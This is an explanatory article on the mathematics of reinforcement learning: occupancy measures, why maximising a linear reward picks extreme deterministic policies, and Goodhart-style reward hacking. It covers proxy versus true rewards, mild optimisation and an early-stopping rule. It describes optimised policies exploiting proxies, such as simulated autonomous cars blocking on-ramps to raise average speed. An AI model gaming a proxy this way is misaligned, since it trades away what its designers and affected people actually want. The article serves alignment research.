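# Why maximising a linear objective produces extreme policies, and the case for milder optimisation

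## What are policies, occupancy measures and proxy rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, to act in ways that maximise the average of a numerical score, called the reward. The reward stands in for what the designers want the system to do, but it seldom captures all of it.

Maximising an average score selects an extreme option, because the average is a linear function of how often the system does each thing, and over a flat-sided set of possibilities such a function peaks at a corner. This is risky because designers compare the score with what they want across ordinary behaviour, and a corner can lie far from that, where the score may be wrong. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a version of this point. If an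 objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

### Policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

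A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is deterministic if it takes the same action every time it is in a given state.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

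$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar R_0 + \gamma \bar R_1 + \gamma^2 \bar R_2 + \dots\right)$$

Here $\bar R_t$ is the reward the policy earns on average at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the steps add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of these rewards and is on the same scale as them.

### Occupancy measures

One can also compute the return without following the policy through time. All it takes is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, and the list of those shares is the policy's occupancy measure:

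$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hallway, where it can wait or enter the kitchen. Once in the kitchen, it scrubs forever. Scrubbing earns a reward of 1 per step, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot enters at once, its occupancy measure puts 0.1 on entering and 0.9 on scrubbing. If it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to enter, the shares are about 0.091 for waiting, 0.091 for entering and 0.818 for scrubbing. The returns are 0.9 and 0.818, the same as the shares for scrubbing, because nothing else earns a reward.

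That holds in general:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The proof uses the fact that exactly one state-action pair occurs at each step. The reward at step $t$ therefore equals the sum, over all pairs, of $R(s,a)$ times 1 if that pair occurs at $t$ and 0 if it does not. The expectation of this sum is $\bar R_t$. We substitute it into the formula for the return and add over time before adding over pairs. Each $R(s,a)$ is then multiplied by exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$.

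Rewards enter this formula only as fixed weights, so an equal mixture of two occupancy measures has a return halfway between theirs. Expected reward is a linear objective in this sense. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) build their analysis on this fact in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They also point out that little is lost in moving from policies to occupancy measures, because the occupancy measure determines the action probabilities in any state the policy visits. For the robot with the coin, waiting takes 0.091 of the 0.182 spent in the hallway, so the probability of waiting there is one half. In a state the policy never reaches, the occupancy measure is zero and does not determine the action probabilities.

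Papers differ on whether to include the factor $1-\gamma$ in the occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, so their occupancy measures sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The factor doesn't change the ranking of policies, but including it makes the occupancy measure a probability distribution, which the divergences defined below require.

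### Proxy rewards and true rewards

This mathematics applies whether or not the reward is the right one. The proxy reward is the reward the system is trained on, and the true reward is the one that would express what its designers want. The two differ because hard tasks are difficult to specify. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car in *Correlated Proxies*. Its reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and more, each with a suitable weight. Learning the reward from human judgements replaces this difficulty with another. Karwowski and colleagues note that a learned reward can be accurate on the behaviour in its training data and still fail on the behaviour that optimisation produces.

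Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive as usual, the proxy is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed has the autonomous cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely and average speed rises, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

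Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward. This definition leaves open what the lower true reward is compared with, and how good a proxy must be before its failure counts as hacking. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would lower true reward, for example, but nobody would say the system had exploited a reasonable measure. Laidlaw and colleagues settle both questions with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the trusted or typical behaviour against which departures are measured. They also call it the "base policy". In the traffic case it is a model of ordinary human driving.

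Their first condition is that proxy $\tilde R$ and true reward $R$ have a positive correlation $r$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, each pair weighted by its occupancy:

$$r = \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\;\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\;\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes a policy that gains true reward and then loses part of the gain under further training, so long as it still earns more true reward than the reference policy.

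### Distance from the reference policy

For language models, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example responses. People compare pairs of responses drawn from that model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is therefore most reliable on text like the reference model's own, and a policy trained hard to maximise its reward may drift to text where the reward model is inaccurate.

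The basic measure of such drift is the density ratio, the number of times more probable a state-action pair is under the new policy than under the reference policy:

$$L(s,a) = \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that this ratio averages exactly 1 under the reference policy. A policy can therefore make some pairs more common only by making others rarer. They also discuss pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the denominator is zero and the correlation condition places no limit on the true reward. The true reward on those pairs can be arbitrarily bad, and the proxy will still count as correlated.

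Two summaries of the density ratio appear throughout the literature. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of its logarithm under the new policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\log L(s,a)$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and rises slowly as the new policy concentrates on things the reference policy rarely does. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1:

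$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,L(s,a) - 1$$

It is also zero for identical distributions, but because it has no logarithm, it is far more sensitive to a few very large ratios. Huang and colleagues use the average ratio, without subtracting 1, as a "coverage coefficient". The higher this coefficient is, the less we can learn from data gathered under the reference policy about how well the new policy will do.

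Developers use these quantities as regularisers, terms added to the objective that penalise some property of the policy. Huang and colleagues describe the standard method for language models as maximising reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the reference model. Developers can compute either divergence on occupancy measures, as above, or on the action probabilities in each state. The two methods agree for a single decision but can give very different results over many steps.

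### A decision with five actions

A single decision with one state and five actions, A to E, illustrates all these quantities. Because there are no later steps, the occupancy of an action is the probability that the policy takes it. In each row of the table, the last three columns describe the policy that always takes that row's action (logarithms are natural).

| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
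|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.61 | 4 |
| D | 0.099 | 4 | 4 | 10.1 | 2.31 | 9.1 |
| E | 0.001 | 10 | −100 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 |

The reference policy earns an average proxy reward of $0.40 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 3 + 0.099 \times 4 + 0.001 \times 10 = 2.006$. Its average true reward is slightly lower, at 1.896, because once in a thousand decisions it takes E and loses 100. A policy that maximises the proxy takes E every time, so its proxy reward is 10 and its true reward is −100. This is reward hacking on the broad definition. Switching from always taking D to always taking E multiplies the density ratio by about 100, the KL divergence by three and the chi-squared divergence by about 110.

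The proxy equals the true reward on A to D, so an engineer who compared the two over 500 decisions by the reference policy would have a 61% chance of never seeing E, in which case the correlation would look perfect. Over the full distribution, the correlation is about 0.05, because E is very rare and very bad and accounts for most of the variance in true reward. The correlation is still positive, so the example also barely meets the narrower definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

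The example illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is, because we chose E's true reward of −100 to produce it. If E's true reward had also been 10, the same maximiser would have made the best possible choice, and any caution about E would only have reduced the true reward.

### The term "mild optimisation"

An agent that stopped at D would have earned 4 on both scales. Seeking a good score in this way, without pushing the objective to its maximum, is usually called "mild optimization". The name dates from 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In May of that year, MIRI (2016) listed mild optimization as the seventh of eight problems in a new research programme. The aim was to be able to tell a system "don't try too hard", in case the limits on its side effects turned out to be flawed. Taylor and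 colleagues set out the full programme in a paper that July, describing a system that stops once it has achieved its goal pretty well and doesn't spend further resources on the absolute optimum. In an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, a system asked to paint one car pink paints one car pink and stops. The entry also lists less common names for the idea, including "soft optimization" and "regularized optimization".

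These early descriptions rely on the idea of effort, which does not quite fit the five-action case, where E is no harder to find than D. Satisficing, the strategy of accepting any option above a threshold, is not enough either, because a rule that accepts any proxy reward of at least 4 also permits E. Taylor and colleagues make the same objection using a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the target. They discuss the quantiliser, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of the reference policy's actions, as a more promising direction. They also list a regulariser against "optimizing too hard", but thought it unclear how to build one because it was unclear how to measure optimisation.

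## Why does maximising expected reward lead to a deterministic policy?

For a single decision, a policy that randomises among several actions earns a weighted average of their rewards, which can't exceed the largest of those rewards. This is why the proxy maximiser in the five-action example always takes E.

Over many steps, an action also affects later states, so comparing actions by their immediate rewards is no longer enough. The same reasoning works if we average occupancy measures instead of actions. We need to establish which occupancy measures are achievable and that each is a mixture of those that deterministic policies produce.

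### The policy polytope

The cleaning robot can't spend all its discounted time in the kitchen, because it starts in the hallway. In general, the discounted time in a state has to equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there. If $\nu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, an occupancy measure must satisfy

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

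with every $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$. These are the flow constraints. To derive them, separate step 0 from the later steps. Step 0 has weight $1-\gamma$ and contributes $(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$. To be in $s$ at any later step, the process must have been at some pair $(s',a')$ one step before and then moved to $s$. Each step has $\gamma$ times the weight of the step before it, which explains the $\gamma$ in front of the sum. Adding the equations over all states shows that the total of the shares equals $1-\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times itself, so the total must be 1.

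Every solution of the flow constraints is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Given a solution $\mu$, we can recover the action probabilities as we did for the robot with the coin, and choose any probabilities in states whose share of the time is zero. Once we fix these probabilities, the only unknowns in the equations are the shares of time in each state, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Both $\mu$ and the policy's occupancy measure satisfy them, so the two must be equal. Karwowski and colleagues take this correspondence from Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994).

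The achievable occupancy measures are therefore the points that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. They form a bounded convex shape with flat sides, called the policy polytope. Maximising return over it means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is called a linear program. Karwowski and colleagues add that with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope lies in a space of $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. This equals the number of action probabilities a designer can set freely, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

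A policy with memory, such as a clock or a record of past states, can't earn a higher return. Its occupancy measure obeys the same flow constraints, because their derivation didn't assume that the policy was memoryless. Some memoryless policy therefore has the same occupancy measure and earns the same return. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives this result for far more general sets of states and actions.

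### Splitting a random policy into deterministic ones

Karwowski and colleagues prove that every achievable occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Their proof removes one deterministic policy at a time:

1. Take a policy $\pi$ that randomises in some state it visits. Build a deterministic policy $d$ by picking, in each state, one action that $\pi$ takes there with positive probability. Since $\pi$ sometimes does everything that $d$ does, $\mu_\pi$ is positive wherever $\mu_d$ is.
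2. Find the largest number $\alpha$ for which $\mu_\pi - \alpha\mu_d$ has no negative entry. It is above 0 because of step 1. It is below 1 because the two measures differ and both sum to 1.
3. Rescale the remainder to $y = (\mu_\pi - \alpha\mu_d)/(1-\alpha)$. It has no negative entries, and it satisfies the flow constraints because $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_d$ do. So $y$ is the occupancy measure of some policy, and $\mu_\pi = \alpha\mu_d + (1-\alpha)y$.
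4. At least one entry that was positive in $\mu_\pi$ is zero in $y$. If the policy behind $y$ still randomises in a state it visits, repeat the procedure on $y$. Each round removes a positive entry, so the procedure must end, and it can only end at a deterministic policy.

Step 3 shows that the occupancy measure of a randomised policy is a mixture of two other achievable points. A corner cannot be such a mixture, so every corner comes from a deterministic policy.

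The procedure also shows that some deterministic policy achieves the maximum return. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the return of $\pi$ is a weighted average of the returns of the deterministic policies in the mixture, and at least one of them has a return as high as that of $\pi$. There are only $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so one of them is best, and no randomised policy can beat it. The number of deterministic policies grows quickly, and ten states with four actions each already allow about a million.

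Conversely, the occupancy measure $\mu_d$ of every deterministic policy $d$ is a corner, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a proof. Suppose $\mu_d$ were a mixture of two other occupancy measures. Neither could be positive where $\mu_d$ is zero, because occupancy measures have no negative entries. Both policies would then take the same action as $d$ in every state they visit, so their occupancy measures would equal $\mu_d$, which contradicts the assumption that they differ from it.

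*Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, reaches the same result with a shorter counting proof, which assumes that every state has a positive starting probability. A corner of a linear program with $m$ equations has at most $m$ positive entries. The flow constraints contain one equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are states. Each state needs at least one because the process can start there, so each has exactly one.

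### An example with two states

For example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. The process starts in state 1, and the discount factor is 1/2. Staying in state 1 earns a reward of 1, staying in state 2 earns 3, and moving in either direction earns 0. The polytope has $2 \times (2-1) = 2$ dimensions and is a triangle, whose corners are listed in the first three rows of the table.

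| Policy | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move to state 2, then stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always move | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Move from state 1 with probability 1/2, then stay in state 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/3 |

There are four deterministic policies but only three corners. A policy that stays in state 1 never reaches state 2, so its choice of action in state 2 doesn't affect its occupancy measure.

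Return is linear in occupancy measures but not in action probabilities, as the random policy in the last row illustrates. In state 1, this policy is equally likely to stay or move, but its return is two-thirds of the way from 1 to 1.5. Its occupancy measure is also two-thirds of the way between those two corners. If the policy moves with probability $p$ at each step, its return is $(1+2p)/(1+p)$, which is not linear in $p$.

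The two scales differ because the policy chooses again at every step whether to stay or move. If it tossed the coin only at the start and kept to the result, its return would be exactly halfway, at 1.25. Keeping to the result requires memory, but a memoryless policy that moves with probability 1/3 at each step has the same occupancy measure and return.

### Ties and added constraints

A random policy can still be as good as the best deterministic one. If staying in state 2 earned 2 instead of 3, the first two corners would both return 1, and so would every policy on the edge between them, whatever its value of $p$. When several corners tie for the maximum, all mixtures of them are optimal, and these form a face of the polytope. If every action earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal. Near a tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimum from one corner to another. When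 staying in state 2 earns 1.99, the only optimal corner is the policy that stays in state 1, and at 2.01 it is the policy that moves.

Extra constraints can make randomness necessary for memoryless policies. Suppose the designers also require that the process spend at most a quarter of its discounted time in state 2. This cuts off the corner with return 1.5 and creates a new corner halfway along the edge, with return 1.25. The memoryless policy there moves from state 1 with probability 1/3. The only deterministic memoryless behaviour that meets the limit is to stay in state 1 forever, for a return of 1. A deterministic policy with a clock can match the random one in this case by staying for one step, moving, and then staying in state 2, which gives the same occupancy measure.

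Constraints require only a limited amount of randomness. Each constraint adds a row to the linear program, which allows a corner one more positive entry. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ constraints on long-run averages, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, allow infinitely many states and actions and add up rewards without discounting. In that setting, every corner with a finite total is still deterministic, and under mild conditions a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies solves a problem with $K$ constraints.

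The finite case does not require discounting either. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that corners correspond to deterministic policies for long-run average rewards. The proof assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

### Hidden states, opponents and nonlinear objectives

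The theorem assumes that the policy can respond to the true state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which it can't. Two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns $R$ and switches to the other state, while the other earns $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged. The action that earns $R$ in one state earns $-R$ in the other.

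With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always takes the same action earns 1 at best on the first step and −1 forever after, for a return of −0.8. Tossing a coin at each step gives a return of 0. Randomising does better because a memoryless agent has to behave identically in both states, so it can't reach the best corner of the polytope. An agent that remembers its last action does better still, because it can alternate between the two actions for a return of at least 0.8.

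Finding the best memoryless policy under partial observation is also NP-hard, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), so no known efficient method works in every case. However, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) prove in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* that at least one optimal memoryless policy randomises only to a limited extent.

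Games need randomness for a different reason. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices, while a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent's behaviour is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, so the theorem still applies and some deterministic reply is optimal. The theorem fails when the opponent adapts to the policy, because the score then depends on the worst reply and is no longer linear.

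An objective can also be nonlinear without any opponent. One example is the entropy of the occupancy measure, $-\sum\mu\log\mu$, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its time over state-action pairs. In the two-state example, the corners have entropies of 0, 0.69 and 0.64, while the random policy in the last row of the table has an entropy of 1.10. An agent meant to explore everything evenly should therefore randomise. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use entropy to prove that no fixed reward can reproduce some goals of this kind, because any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and every deterministic policy may be suboptimal for such a goal. They solve these problems by changing the reward each round, maximising each new reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and averaging the resulting occupancy measures.

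Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are regularisers that make the objective nonlinear in this way. But a nonlinear objective can still have its maximum at a corner. This happens whenever a mixture of policies never scores higher than the weighted average of their individual scores.

Whether randomness or memory is useful can also depend on the details of the goal. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) consider an agent that must spread its visits to states evenly within a single run, rather than on average over many runs. They prove that a deterministic policy with memory is sufficient for this goal, and that memoryless policies generally fall short even if they randomise.

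### One prompt and many possible responses

The polytope is much simpler for a language model that answers a single prompt. If we treat the whole response as one action, there are no later states to affect, so the flow constraints require only that the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. The polytope is then a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner per response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes in), a simplex for 100-token responses has about $10^{470}$ corners.

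The optimal model gives the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They note that when several responses tie for the highest score, the model can divide its probability among them but gives none to any other response. With many prompts, the optimal model gives one best response to each.

The policy would collapse onto one response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so Korbak and colleagues treat the collapse as a separate problem from a faulty reward. They argue that people would still want variety from a model, but concede that for translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output.

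### What training reaches

The theorem concerns exact optima, and training may stop well short of one. Müller, Çayci and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, analyse an idealised training method. It improves the policy continuously, with exact gradients, and measures the size of each change by its effect on the occupancy measure. If training starts from an occupancy measure $\mu_0$ in which every entry is positive, the policy at time $t$ is the one that maximises

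$$J(\pi,R) - \frac{1}{t}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)$$

So at any finite time, the policy is the same as if the developers had applied a KL penalty that weakens as training goes on. The policy stays in the interior of the polytope, where every state-action pair has positive occupancy. Its return falls short of the maximum by at most $D_{\text{KL}}(\mu^* \,\|\, \mu_0)/t$, where $\mu^*$ is an optimal occupancy measure. Late in training, this gap shrinks exponentially.

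For a single decision, this method multiplies the starting probability of each action by $e^{t \times \text{reward}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the five-action example, starting from the reference policy and using the proxy reward, the probability of E rises from 0.1% to 4.6% at $t = 0.5$, 63% at $t = 1$ and 99.9% at $t = 2$. It never reaches 100%, but the difference soon matters little in practice.

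When corners tie for the highest expected reward, any mixture of them solves the linear program, and the starting point determines which one training approaches. Müller and colleagues show that this is the optimal occupancy measure with the smallest KL divergence from $\mu_0$. If D also had a proxy reward of 10, the policy would approach 99% D and 1% E, because the reference policy takes D 99 times as often as E.

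Real training differs from this model. Developers estimate gradients from samples and stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every state, so it may be unable to represent the best corner.

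## Why does pushing a proxy reward to its maximum lose true reward?

The proxy and the true reward are two linear functions on the same policy polytope, and they may peak at different corners. Training on the proxy can therefore raise true reward for a while and then lower it as the policy moves towards the proxy's corner. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically, measure how often it occurs in small simulated environments, and derive a rule for stopping training before true reward starts to fall.

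### The angle between two rewards

A reward is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so we can draw it as an arrow in the same space as the occupancy measures. The distance between two arrows is a poor guide to how differently the rewards rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves the arrow a long way without changing the ranking. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

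Some changes to the reward vector's direction also leave the ranking of policies unchanged. One is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state and adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. By the flow constraints, this shifts every policy's return by the same amount, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_s \nu(s)\Phi(s)$.

Karwowski and colleagues remove this irrelevant part by projecting the reward onto the directions in which achievable occupancy measures can differ. We write $MR$ for the projection of $R$. The projected angle $\theta$ between a proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ is the angle between $M\tilde R$ and $MR$. For a single decision, the action probabilities must sum to 1, so any changes to them must sum to 0. Projecting a reward therefore means subtracting the average reward over the actions from each action's reward.

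The angle is 0° exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 180° when they rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly orthogonal, so the angle between unrelated rewards is usually near 90°.

When the angle $\theta$ between the projected rewards is small, maximising the proxy can lose only a limited amount of true return. A policy's regret is the gap between its true return and the highest achievable true return. If we rescale both projected rewards to length 1, their difference has length $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The regret of the policy that maximises the proxy is then at most this length times the distance between its occupancy measure and that of the best policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case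 regret for a family of reward distances that includes the projected angle. They also show that any other distance with both kinds of bound must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

### Steepest ascent through the polytope

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the available direction that raises proxy reward fastest per unit of distance. They expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path.

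Inside the polytope, the path can move in any direction, so it runs parallel to $M\tilde R$. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°, moving this way also raises true reward. Eventually the path hits a face, where the occupancy of some state-action pair has reached zero and can't go lower. The path then follows the face in the allowed direction closest to $M\tilde R$. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, and then true reward starts to fall.

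Maximising a proxy reward can lose true reward even when there are only three actions to choose from. Suppose the proxy rewards for actions X, Y and Z are 0, 4 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 5 and 4. Both sets average 3, and subtracting that average gives projected rewards of (−3, 1, 2) for the proxy and (−3, 2, 1) for the true reward, which are only 22° apart. Training starts from the policy that chooses uniformly at random.

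| Point on the path | X | Y | Z | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Proxy maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

At first, training moves probability away from X, which scores lowest on both rewards. Once X has no probability left, training can raise the proxy only by moving probability from Y to Z, which lowers true reward. True reward peaks at 4.44 and ends at 4, still above its starting value of 3, so a drop like this need not leave the system worse than it was before training.

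The true reward can start falling at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face, which is 11° in the example. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a fall. If the true rewards were 0, 3 and 6, the angle between the two rewards would be 19°, which is larger than 11°, but the move from Y to Z would still raise true reward.

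The risk of losing true reward grows as training continues, because the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Suppose one stretch were steeper than the stretch before it. Because the polytope is convex, it would contain the straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one. That line would gain as much proxy reward as the two stretches together, over a shorter distance, so it would be steeper than the earlier stretch. Steepest ascent would then have taken that line instead. So the path turns further from the proxy's direction at each face, which leaves more room for the true reward to fall.

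### How often true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in a 2023 experiment with four kinds of small environment:

- gridworlds with 2 to 14 squares on each side, in which the agent moves or waits and two opposite corners end the run
- cliff worlds, which are gridworlds where the agent must reach a corner without falling off the bottom row, and where any move beside the cliff has a 50% chance of a fall
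- random environments with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities
- trees in which each action leads to a different branch, and half of the final branches lead back to the root

Each environment had two randomly drawn rewards, with a fixed fraction of the entries set to zero. One was the true reward. Mixing the two in varying proportions produced ten proxies at different angles from it.

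They then trained policies on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, using two methods. One adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities in each state, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the policy less random. The other, known as Boltzmann rationality, takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the proxy reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then behaving optimally. With either method, the policy is uniformly random at zero pressure and optimal for the proxy at full pressure.

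For a single decision, the two methods are identical. In the three-action example, both follow a smooth curve inside the triangle instead of running into its edge. True reward still peaks at about 4.26 and then falls to 4.

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, counting the two training methods separately. True reward at full optimisation pressure was below its earlier peak in 19.3% of them. In the other 80.7%, pushing the proxy to its maximum lost no true reward compared with stopping earlier. The choice of training method made no significant difference.

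The 19.3% includes drops of any size, and many were small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues rescaled returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The average drop was below 0.03 on all their fitted lines for the number of states, the number of actions and the discount factor.

The follow-ups also support the geometric explanation, though not strongly. Drops were larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider (correlation 0.29). This explains only about 8% of the variation, but it was the strongest reported correlation with drop size. Agents that discounted the future more heavily had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear in larger environments, at least within the range tested. The paper calls the effect of the number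 of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06.

The proxies behind the 19.3% figure have random errors, and nobody designed them to capture a goal, so we shouldn't treat the figure as the probability that a real proxy will fail. When Karwowski and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum, one commenter called the assumption of randomly selected rewards "extremely dubious" and added that reinforcement learning on language models probably looks very different from gradient ascent over occupancy measures. Failure was more common in an older experiment with hand-made proxies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in 5 of 9 such settings. But Pan and colleagues built those proxies to study misspecification, so their figure isn't an estimate for ordinary practice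 either.

### When to stop

Designers observe only the proxy reward during training, so they can't see true reward fall. But if they know the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, they can tell when true reward could start to fall.

Suppose training is about to move in a direction at an angle $\alpha$ from the projected proxy. Each unit of distance then gains $\cos(\alpha)\,\|M\tilde R\|$ of proxy reward, where $\|M\tilde R\|$ is the length of the projected proxy. The true reward could lie up to $\theta$ away from the proxy on the far side, which would put it at an angle of $\alpha+\theta$ from the direction of movement. If $\alpha+\theta$ is more than 90°, moving that way would lower this possible true reward. The condition is equivalent to $\cos\alpha < \sin\theta$, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend stopping at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

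$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R) - J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|M\tilde R\|$$

In the three-action example, the first stretch gains 3.74 of proxy reward per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71. With $\theta$ at 22°, the threshold is 1.39, so the rule stops training at the edge, where true reward peaks at 4.44.

The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, so training continues while the gain is less than or equal to the threshold. Run as written, the algorithm would stop before the first step, because the gain of 3.74 exceeds the threshold of 1.39, and return the untrained policy. According to the paper's corollary, its proof and the explanation on the Alignment Forum, training should continue while the gain is at or above the threshold and stop when it falls below.

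If the bound on the angle is correct, no step before the stopping point can lower true reward. When the gain per unit of distance never increases, as in steepest ascent, the stopping rule also selects the policy with the best worst-case true reward on the path. If the gain sometimes rises again, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a drop in true reward.

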